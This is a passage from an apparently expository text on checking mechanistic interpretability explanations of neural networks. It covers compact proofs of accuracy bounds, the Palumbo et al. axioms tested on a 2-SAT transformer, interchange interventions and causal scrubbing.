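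Zero-patching avoids this problem, because zeros carry no information about the image, but it can make the search keep neurons that carry no information either. If a neuron has the value 5 for every image, setting it to zero may change the output so much that the search has to keep it. A proof for one fixed patch also doesn't cover other patches. With only the left neuron of B in the circuit, zero-patching gives an error of x + 1 and mean-patching an error of x, so the circuit passes only with zero-patching near x = −1 and only with mean-patching near x = 0. Patches from images of other classes would better test whether the circuit is enough on its own, but the verifier would have to cover a much larger region.

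The proof also doesn't show what each component in the circuit does. To explain {v₂, v₄} in the toy network, someone still has to work out that v₂ carries x₁ and v₄ carries x₁ ⊕ x₂. Hadad and colleagues attempt this informally for a photograph of a bird. The proved circuit contains a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacks. On an altered copy of the photograph, this filter responds strongly in the lower part, where much of the alteration is, and the researchers suggest it may help stabilise the output. They checked this by looking at activation maps for a single image and did not try to prove it.

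*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the related point that such methods certify how a circuit behaves but do not identify a unique correct circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead offers a statistical guarantee that the chosen circuit stays the same after small changes to the dataset used to find it.

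## Does a proof built from an explanation show that the explanation is right?

You can prove how accurate a network is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them, but this takes too long when the set is large. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to reach a similar conclusion with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to write a proof that the network is accurate, then judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the proved accuracy is to the true accuracy.

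### Accuracy bounds from explanations

A compact proof establishes a statement of the form

accuracy of the network ≥ b,

where the accuracy is an average over all possible inputs. The network may therefore fail on some of them, which a robustness proof would not allow.

The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The argument is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

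The explanation helps people write the program, but the proof can't assume that the explanation is true. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built VeriX+, give their program the explanation as an extra input. They require the program to return a valid bound even if the explanation is false, though a bad explanation can make that bound low. Both teams reason about real numbers and leave rounding errors to later work.

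Two proofs about a network's accuracy need no explanation of how the network works. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. The other extreme takes no computation and proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is a vacuous (true but uninformative) bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good explanation as one that improves the trade-off between these extremes, by giving a tighter bound with the same computation or the same bound with less.

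Every explanation leaves out part of the network. Unlike a patching experiment, a proof has to assume that the omitted part takes the values that do the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part gives the correct answer a lead of 3 points over the next-best answer, and the unexplained part can change this lead by at most 2. The correct answer must lead by at least 1 point, so the input counts as correct. If the explained part gives a lead of only 1 point, the input counts as wrong, even if the unexplained part increases the lead.

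### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the method on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each one reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64^4) possible inputs. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

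The networks have a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. The head gives each of the four numbers an attention score sᵢ, which depends on that number and on the last number in the sequence. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^sᵢ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄).

Each number also has a list of 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The head averages the four lists using these weights, and a direct path adds another list that depends only on the last number. The network outputs the answer with the highest total score.

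By studying the weights of one network, the researchers arrived at an explanation with two steps:

- *Attend to the largest number.* The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the sequence 47, 12, 50, 30, the 50 gets about 41 times the weight of the 47.
- *Copy it.* Each number's list usually has its highest score at the number itself. This fails for numbers below about 7, but that matters only when all four are that small, which is true of about 0.01% of inputs.

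They then checked the explanation against all 151 networks. The attention scores form a table with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number that the head can attend to. The main pattern in this table, in which scores rise with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing its effect on attention left the average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%.

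### Why pure sequences are enough

The first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Take one wrong answer, and let dᵢ be the amount by which the i-th number's list favours it over the correct answer. Let u be the same quantity for the direct path. The correct answer beats this rival if

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + u < 0.

The weights share a positive denominator and add up to 1, so multiplying by that denominator gives an equivalent condition:

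e^s₁(d₁ + u) + e^s₂(d₂ + u) + e^s₃(d₃ + u) + e^s₄(d₄ + u) < 0.

If we ignore the order of the numbers and fix the last one, each term depends on only one number. In the sequence 20, 5, 50, 30, the largest number (50) and the last number (30) contribute fixed terms. The 20 and the 5 contribute h(20) + h(5), where h stands for the term above. This sum can't be greater than both 2h(20) and 2h(5). So if the network is right on 20, 20, 50, 30 and on 5, 5, 50, 30, it is also right on 20, 5, 50, 30.

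Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it contains at most one value besides the largest number and the last one. They prove a version of this result, which they call convexity, that also accounts for order by assuming the worst possible one. The proof can't rely only on the fact that an average lies between its lowest and highest values. If it allowed any weights, it would have to cover a head that gives the largest number no weight, and the bound would be 0%.

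The number of pure cases grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2^47 needed for brute force. It proves that the network's average accuracy is at least 95.3%. This bound is below the true accuracy because a sequence counts as wrong if the network might fail on any of the related pure sequences in any order.

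The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The cubic proof still checks every combination of largest number, last number and third value. To avoid this, the sub-cubic proofs use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number. Numbers far below the largest get little weight, so the proofs can assume their worst-case contribution instead of checking each one. They count the model as wrong on any sequence where another number is too close to the largest. They also replace the direct path with its worst case over all last numbers.

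Gross and colleagues tried 100 sub-cubic proofs besides the cubic and brute-force ones. The table shows a selection, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 2^22 | 67.5% |
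| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a lead is the sum of two parts, f = y and g = −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is always z, so its minimum is −1. Minimising each part separately gives 0 for f (at y = 0) and −11 for g (at y = 10), for a total of −11. This total is too low because the two minima use different values of y, which is also why interval bounds failed on network A. The trick moves the average of g over z, which is −y, into the first part. The first part becomes y − y = 0 and the rest of g is at least −1, so the total is −1, which is the true minimum.

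Another trick accounts for the difference between 63.3% and 0.0003%, which is only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer wins, so the proof needs to bound only the differences between scores. For a product of two matrices A and B, the largest difference within row i is at most

Σⱼ |Aᵢⱼ| × (the largest difference within row j of B).

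The program can compute this without multiplying the matrices.

Comparing the 151 networks shows more directly that the quality of the explanation matters. Some of the proofs replace the attention table with its strongest pattern, so they should work best on networks where that pattern is most dominant. For one of these proofs, the pattern's dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound across networks. The program and the amount of computation were the same for every network, so a better fit between explanation and network seems to have led to a tighter bound.

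Across different proofs, the relationship is the reverse, and those that use more of the explanation generally have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the combined data. Proofs that rely more on the explanation are also shorter, and a shorter proof discards more detail. The researchers estimate how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it must still check one by one. The count is about 2^30 for brute force, 2^14 for the cubic proof and 2^12 to 2^13 for the sub-cubic ones.

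### Why small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them in full is one of the most compute-intensive steps that remain, so Gross and colleagues tried to bound the table from the individual matrices. They kept the main pattern in each matrix and treated the rest as error. These errors were small and looked like random noise, but the worst-case bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound was trivial.

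A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Each matrix multiplication here adds up 32 products, so an entry in the product of four matrices is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If each term is an error of size e with a random sign, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about √32,768 × e ≈ 181e. If all the signs agreed, the total would be 32,768e, and a proof has to allow for that case unless it can rule it out.

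The program could rule out the errors lining up by multiplying the matrices, but the proof is meant to avoid that step. A proof that takes less computation would need some known structure in the errors that prevents them from lining up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason of this kind exists, and suggest accepting heuristic estimates of the typical error instead of a proof. The difficulty probably increases with depth, since errors can combine further at each additional layer.

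### Modular addition as numerical integration

The same difficulty appears in networks with ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that use the Pizza procedure to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Earlier researchers had learned what the ReLU layer computes by running it on every input, but not how the layer computes it.

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to a single frequency k, and that each has its own phase φᵢ, or position on the circle. When a neuron passes its result on to a possible answer c, its phase is almost exactly doubled. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the neurons with the same frequency together compute

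Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) cos(kc + 2φᵢ).

This resembles the standard method of approximating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, where each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many evenly spaced neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

The right-hand side is highest when c is the correct sum.

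To check the explanation, the researchers bounded the difference between the rectangles and the integral. They split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first part is linear and easy to handle separately. For the second part, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at a distance r from a neuron's phase, the rectangle is off by at most 2r. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons and gives one bound for all values of a, b and c. The bound also includes a small term for phases that are not exactly doubled.

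In the main network, which used four frequencies, the true error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, and the proved bound was 48% to 70%. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, but the naive bound in their comparison is already 85%. They attribute the gap between the true error and the proved bound to errors that cancel. The rectangles are too dense in some places and too sparse in others, and they know of no way to prove with little computation how much these errors offset each other.

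The method also worked on other networks. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. These networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the true errors were below 10% in 82% of them. The median bound for this group was 40%.

These bounds concern the output of one layer and do not prove that the network gives the right answer for any pair of numbers. They also did not show that the explanation was incomplete. When Yip and colleagues fitted formulas to the network's final scores, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula for only 86%, although the network uses the Pizza procedure. This mismatch came from a weaker signal at twice each neuron's main frequency, which the integral explanation had left out. The signal strengthens the correct answer for pairs of numbers where the Pizza signal almost disappears.

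### Proofs without a handwritten argument

In all of this work, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general procedure based on a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe activations in many layers as combinations of a few features from one shared list. The proof follows these features through the network and bounds the error of the description at each layer:

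error after layer l ≤ Kₗ × (error before layer l) + (new error at layer l),

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an initial error would grow 81-fold, even before adding the new errors.

The experiments mainly used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were vacuous, meaning too loose to guarantee anything, for the whole model, though not within a single layer of neurons. Much of the new error comes from neurons that respond to several features at once. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but in ordinary crosscoders that feature supplied an average of just 30% of the neuron's total input from features.

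The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. A strong penalty raised the share to 80% but also increased the error in reconstructing the model's activations by about 20%. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered when the penalty was weaker, compared with 10% when there was no penalty. The penalty changes only the crosscoder, so it makes the description easier to use in a proof without changing the model. The researchers have not yet fully worked out the corresponding error term for attention, and they describe the procedure as possible only in principle.

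### Rival explanations of the same networks

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations that different teams had proposed for the same kind of network. The network takes two elements of the group S5, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Its task is to output the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120² = 14,400 possible input pairs. The network has a single layer of ReLU neurons and scores each of the 120 possible answers.

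Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they did not explain how ReLU neurons could do this. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed an explanation based on cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to the third place. Each neuron responds in nearly the same way to every member of a coset. The neuron's input is close to zero when the correct answer belongs to a certain set. Otherwise, the neuron favours answers outside that set. Many such neurons together could eliminate all the wrong answers.

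Wu and colleagues also found that, in the simplest case, the neurons use five evenly spaced vectors in a four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement of the objects only reorders these vectors. There is at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Changing the inputs changes which neuron handles which pair, but the sum over all 25 pairs stays the same. In an ideal network of this kind, the correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for every input, and running the network once is enough to find that margin.

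Their program uses this in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the lead M of the correct answer in the idealised network.
3. Compare the weights of the two networks to find a limit L on how much the real network's scores can reduce this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which M is greater than L. The real network must be right on all of them.

The researchers trained 100 networks on this task. They also wrote a program of the same kind for the coset explanation.

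| Explanation used | Networks | Average proved accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | All tested | 0% | not reported |
| Five vectors and similar sets | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Five vectors and similar sets | The 55 found to fit | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The bounds averaged 50.4%, but about half the networks had bounds near 100%, including 45 with at least 95%, while most of the others had 0%. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for every neuron in a group varied. Another 45 networks had such deviations, and the reported averages imply that their bounds were close to 0%. These low bounds are partly by design, since the program checks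 for these conditions, but the researchers discovered the deviations only because the proofs had failed.

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with causal interventions, which change something inside the network and observe the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group can't be divided into cosets in any useful way, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks. The results were nevertheless similar:

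| Intervention | Accuracy, S5 | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Swapping the weights would disrupt almost any network that had learned different weights for its two inputs. These interventions are also less specific than interchange interventions, which replace one internal value at a time and test the change that the explanation predicts. Failing the less specific tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them did little to support it. By contrast, Wu and colleagues argue that a tight bound from a compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it.

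### From the bound to the explanation

A compact proof establishes a theorem about the network's accuracy, not about the explanation. The evidence for the explanation comes from the steps of the proof, particularly from how little the guaranteed accuracy falls when the proof replaces the real network with the one the explanation describes.

The steps of a proof can distinguish networks that the theorem can't. For example, networks A and B have the same outputs for inputs from −1 to 1. The earlier explanation says that the left neuron contributes the positive part of x and the right neuron the negative part. In network A, both contributions match the explanation exactly, so the proof has no error to allow for. In network B, the left neuron contributes twice the positive part, and the right neuron, together with the constant 1, contributes −x. At x = 1, the left contribution is 1 higher than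 the explanation predicts and the right is 1 lower. These errors cancel in the output, but a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for a total error of up to 1.

A tight bound is good evidence for an explanation only if the proof also takes much less computation than brute force, which gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the network. For the S5 networks, the proof needed about a third of the computation of brute force, which takes only two seconds. The method of Wu and colleagues should save more on larger groups, where brute force becomes much slower. This comparison counts only the computation needed to run the program, not the work of finding the explanation and writing the argument.

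The bound supports only the parts of an explanation that the proof uses. The cubic proof for the max-of-four networks gives a bound of 95.3%, but it uses only the separation into attention, copying and a direct path, and the fact that order matters little. It would work just as well if attention did not rise steadily with size, as long as the network still gave the right answers on pure sequences. The sub-cubic proofs do depend on attention rising steadily with size, and the best one in the table gives a bound of 70.2%.

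A vacuous bound is harder to interpret because the proof itself may be the cause. For the max-of-four networks, a better way of bounding one error raised the result from 0.0003% to 63.3% without changing the explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset program may also make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. The coset explanation's main observation about individual neurons was true of all the S5 networks they examined, and it follows from their own explanation. But the coset explanation is incomplete because it doesn't specify how strongly the neurons respond or how their effects combine, so the proof had to assume the worst about both.

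Better proof techniques would prevent some good explanations from failing this way, but they could also weaken the test. In network B, the two errors cancel at every input from −1 to 1. A proof that bounded the errors together would establish that B's output is correct, even though the proof was built from an explanation that does not match B's computation.

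## Can each step of an explanation be matched to a step in the network?

Network B computes 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1. For inputs from −1 to 1, the errors in the explanation "it adds the positive and negative parts of x" cancel in the network's output but are visible in its hidden neurons. One can catch such errors by treating the explanation as a program and comparing it with the network after every step. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into four conditions, called axioms, modelled on abstract interpretation.

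### Translating between network and explanation

The researchers divide the network into a sequence of components, such as its layers, and the explanation into the same number of steps. An abstraction map α, which earlier sections called the correspondence map, translates the activations after each component into the values that the explanation uses at that point. A concretisation map γ turns the explanation's values back into activations that the network can continue from. Someone has to construct new versions of both maps for every explanation.

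For the explanation above, α can map the left hidden neuron to p, the positive part of x, and the right one to n, the negative part. The map γ then sends p and n back to the same two neurons.

In standard abstract interpretation, a description must include every value the program could produce. The axioms use the maps from abstract interpretation but only require α to give the right value on most inputs, so they don't guarantee that a description includes every possible value.

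### The four axioms

- *Prefix equivalence:* run the network and the explanation from the start to the same point. After translation with α, the network's activations should equal the explanation's values.
- *Component equivalence:* translate the network's activations just before one component and apply only the matching step of the explanation. The result should equal the translated activations just after that component.
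- *Prefix replaceability:* run the explanation from the start to some point, convert its values into activations with γ, and let the network finish. The final output should not change.
- *Component replaceability:* replace a single component of the network with the matching step of the explanation, using α before it and γ after it. Again, the final output should not change.

Each condition may fail on a fraction ε of inputs. If aᵢ(x) stands for the network's activations after component i and hᵢ for step i of the explanation, component equivalence is

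Pr[ αᵢ(aᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁(x))) ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where x comes from a stated distribution of inputs.

Network A, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), meets all four conditions exactly. Network B fails all four at x = 0.5. Its right neuron is 1.5 while n is 0, so both equivalence conditions fail at the first step. If we write the explanation's values into B's hidden neurons, the output becomes 2(0.5) − 0 + 1 = 2 instead of 0.5, so both replaceability conditions fail too.

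### Why checking components separately is not enough

Suppose that each step of an explanation fails component equivalence on at most a fraction e of inputs. The explanation's value after step i + 1 is certainly right if its value after step i was right and step i + 1 passes on that input. The share of inputs with a correct value can therefore fall by at most e at each step. After n steps, the guarantee is

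share of inputs with a correct value ≥ 1 − ne.

If each of 100 steps fails on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on every input. This can happen if each step fails on a different 1% and no later step corrects the error. If the failures were independent, the explanation would hold on at least 0.99^100, or about 37%, of inputs, but the component checks don't establish independence.

For replaceability, Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound only by assuming that γ exactly reverses α and that every component of the network is invertible. ReLU is not invertible because it turns every negative number into 0. They therefore treat the prefix conditions as separate requirements that an explanation must meet.

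### A network that solves logic problems

Their main case study is a small transformer that they trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of two statements is true, as in

(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂).

The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here, making x₀ true and the others false works. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 2^5 = 32 possible assignments. The network received each formula as a string of symbols ending in a colon and predicted whether the next symbol was "s" (satisfiable) or "u" (unsatisfiable). It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

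The network has two blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a layer of ReLU neurons. In the first block, the second variable of each clause attends mostly to itself and to the first variable of the same clause. The second block attends mainly to those positions. The researchers concluded that the first block parses the formula by collecting each clause in one place.

The attention patterns in the second block were not informative, so the researchers examined its 512 ReLU neurons. Only 34 have an appreciable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each one responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The recovered algorithm has three steps: parse the clauses, try assignments, and answer "satisfiable" if any of these neurons responds.

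The researchers trained a small decision tree for each neuron to state exactly what it computes. The tree uses the truth value of the formula under each of the 32 assignments to predict whether the neuron is active, meaning that its activation exceeds 0.5. For example, one neuron is active if the formula is true under FTTFF (x₁ and x₂ true, the rest false) but false under both FFFFT and TTTTT. The researchers limited the trees to four leaves because larger trees were only slightly better at predicting the activations. They also tried a simpler version in which each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula.

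The table gives the reported upper limits on the failure rates. Where the two versions differ, the simpler version's figure is in brackets.

| Axiom | Parse clauses | Try assignments | Combine results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% (30.9%) | 0.43% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 1.28% (0.29%) |
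| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 1.28% (0.29%) | 0.43% |

The parsing step matched on every test formula, provided that "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same clause. The middle step matched least reliably. It fails on a formula if the explanation is wrong about any of the 34 neurons, which happened for almost a fifth of the formulas with trees and almost a third with lists.

The lists match the network's output better than the trees do, although the trees describe the neurons more accurately. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore choose the less accurate description of the neurons. The lists together contain all 32 assignments, so the simpler explanation correctly solves every formula of this kind. It disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, and any other correct solver would get the same 0.29%. The trees miss some satisfiable formulas. For instance,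 if the only satisfying assignments are TFTTF and FFTFF, none of the 34 rules holds, and the explanation wrongly answers "unsatisfiable".

The replaceability results also depend on γ amplifying weak activations. The map α counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but γ sets every active neuron to 2, which is about enough for one neuron to force the answer "satisfiable". Without this amplification, the failure rate for the middle step rose from 1.28% to 24.9% with trees and from 0.29% to 13.5% with lists. The real network sometimes adds up weak signals from several neurons, whereas in the explanation one active neuron is enough.

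To test the prefix conditions, the researchers replaced 1% of the explanation's parsed clauses with random ones. Each formula has ten clauses, so this affected nearly 10% of formulas. The component scores for the later steps did not change, because those checks start from the network's own activations. But the failure rate for prefix equivalence rose from 18.2% to 21.2% at the middle step and from 1.28% to 3.15% at the output.

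Component checks can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Adding up the failure rates for the three steps guarantees agreement at the output on only about 81% of formulas. The measured agreement was almost 99%, because the last step needs only one active neuron, so most errors in the earlier steps don't change the output.

### Modular addition with rounded values

Palumbo and colleagues also re-examined a transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues had trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. In Nanda's explanation, the network uses the Clock procedure. It represents a and b as sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines these into sines and cosines of a + b, and picks the answer whose angles fit best. The original evidence resembled tests of the two component axioms, and the new study added tests of the prefix axioms.

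The axioms require exact equality, which almost never holds between continuous quantities. Without rounding, the equivalence conditions failed completely. For the first step, the researchers rounded the values to three decimal places. For the second, they counted two values as equal if they led to the same final answer in the explanation and the network. With these choices, the explanation matched on every test pair.

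The second choice largely defeats the purpose of the check, because it compares an internal step by its effect on the output. When the researchers instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the equivalence conditions failed with an ε of 1, the worst possible value. They acknowledge that the network does not represent these values exactly as the explanation describes.

Small errors could be enough to cause that failure. The second step produces ten numbers, and every one has to match after rounding. If each were off by 0.05, rounding would change about half of them, so all ten would match for only about one pair in a thousand. A stated tolerance, as in the circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues, would distinguish small errors from large ones, which exact equality after rounding cannot do.

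### From samples to every input

The axioms are statements about probabilities, and the researchers tested them on samples. They report each ε as the upper end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a failure rate using the number of failures in a sample. The parsing step had no failures on about 80,000 formulas. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^80,000, which drops to 5% when p is 0.0000374, the reported ε.

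This is strong statistical evidence but not a proof. Each of the 20 positions in a formula can hold one of ten symbols (five variables and their negations), so there are up to 10^20 formulas. If all were equally likely, a failure rate of 0.0000374 would still allow almost 4 × 10^15 exceptions. The interval also applies only to formulas drawn from the same distribution as the test formulas.

A proof would replace the probability with a universal statement:

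for all x in the set, αᵢ(aᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(aᵢ₋₁(x))).

If this holds exactly at every step, the component results combine, because ne is 0 when e is 0. A verifier could then check one component at a time, as long as the input region for each check contains every activation the earlier components can produce. If each step only has to match within a tolerance, errors could again build up from step to step.

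For most of the 2-SAT explanation, no verifier could prove the universal statement, because the samples already contain counterexamples. Only the parsing step remains a candidate. Several parts of that proof are within reach of present tools:

- *The map α* picks the clause whose stored representation points in the direction closest to the activations. The length of the activation vector affects every candidate equally, so the choice comes down to linear comparisons.
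- *The explanation's step* only rearranges symbols, which a constraint solver can handle exactly.
- *The ReLU neurons* are what verifiers were built for.

The attention layer is harder because it multiplies activations together. The inputs are also a problem because they are separate strings, so any continuous region that contains them includes meaningless mixtures of symbols.

The researchers did prove one fact about the first block for every formula. They split each attention score into parts that depend on the symbols and their positions, and found the lowest and highest value of each part. The attention that a clause's second variable pays to its own clause is then at least

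L / (L + H),

where L adds up e^(lowest score) over the two variables in the clause and H adds up e^(highest score) over all the other symbols it can attend to. This is interval reasoning of the kind that verifiers use. It proves that most of the attention stays within the clause, except in the first clause, where the remainder goes to an opening bracket that carries no useful information. The bound concerns where the block gets its information, and parsing also depends on what the block does with it.

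Modular addition doesn't need a verifier because there are only 113² = 12,769 input pairs. The reported ε corresponds to testing about 8,900 of them without finding a mismatch. Testing the rest would show whether the explanation matches the network on every input, apart from rounding error.

Universal proofs about simplified networks exist, such as those for the merged networks of Bassan and colleagues. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example. But these proofs establish only that the simplified network's possible outputs include the original's, which can be true even if the simplified network does not describe how the original computes its outputs.

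### Swapping activations between inputs

The axioms apply to the network's computation on one input at a time, while causal abstraction, an older approach, combines computations from two or more inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, defines an interchange intervention, in which a researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces some activations with their values from a different input, called the source. The researcher then makes the matching swap in the explanation and checks whether the explanation and the network still agree.

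With 0.5 as the base input and −0.5 as the source, we swap only the right hidden neuron. In the explanation, p stays at 0.5 and n becomes 0.5, so the predicted output is 1. Network A also gives 1. In network B, the right neuron has the value 0.5 at the source, so the output is 2(0.5) − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The swap distinguishes the two networks, even though this test too compares only outputs.

In the full theory, an explanation is a causal abstraction of a network if all its values, including the intermediate ones, match the network's after every permitted intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this is too restrictive, because it requires an explanation to preserve the network's exact behaviour. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the final outputs agree.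 For this measure, they only have to specify which neurons correspond to which quantity. They don't need an explicit map between the intermediate values, because running the network and the explanation on the same inputs gives the corresponding values.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested explanations of how GPT-2 small adds three numbers from 1 to 10, after training it further on that task. In the first four layers, explanations in which the numbers are still separate were highly accurate. In the middle layers, each explanation with a partial sum, such as the sum of the first two numbers, was only partly accurate. By layer 11, only the explanation in which all three numbers have been added fitted. One explanation scored perfectly at every layer, but it was trivial because its only intermediate quantity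 was the answer.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore used different explanations for different inputs and left an input unexplained when no explanation fitted it. They found that explaining more inputs made the explanations less accurate. They call this accuracy "faithfulness", but it measures how often the explanation and the network give the same output after a swap.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the explanation only to decide which activations should be swappable between inputs without harming the network's performance. If two inputs have the same value at some step of the explanation, their corresponding activations should be interchangeable. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, its activation can come from any input. The method makes all these swaps at random and at the same time, working back from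 the output, and measures how much of the network's average performance remains.

In the explanation of A and B, n is 0 for every positive x, so replacing the right neuron's value at x = 0.5 with its value at x = 0.8 should not change the output. The replacement changes nothing in A, but B's output drops from 0.5 to 2(0.5) − 1.8 + 1 = 0.2.

Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. A version with more detail about how the first two heads get their information preserved 88% of the network's performance. Adding detail about the third head reduced this to 72%. In a second test, a popular explanation of how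 a small language model continues repeated text preserved only 35% of performance, which rose to 86% after the researchers added several more pathways.

One of the developers later said that negative results like these had led the team to stop working on interpretability. The developer also doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

### What the swaps can miss

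Because causal scrubbing reports an average, errors on different inputs can cancel. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives an example in which the right answer is 1 if two input bits differ and 0 otherwise. The network returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. A false explanation is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing tests this explanation by replacing the first bit at random. The network is still wrong half the time, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Looking at each input separately would reveal that the explanation is false.

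Palumbo and colleagues argue more broadly that causal scrubbing and interchange intervention accuracy don't directly check whether intermediate values match, because both compare final outputs. They take an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, in which a program computes 1/x on the way to its answer, but the explanation has x at that step. For positive numbers, x and 1/x carry the same information, so every swap has the effect that the explanation predicts, and both methods give the explanation a perfect score.

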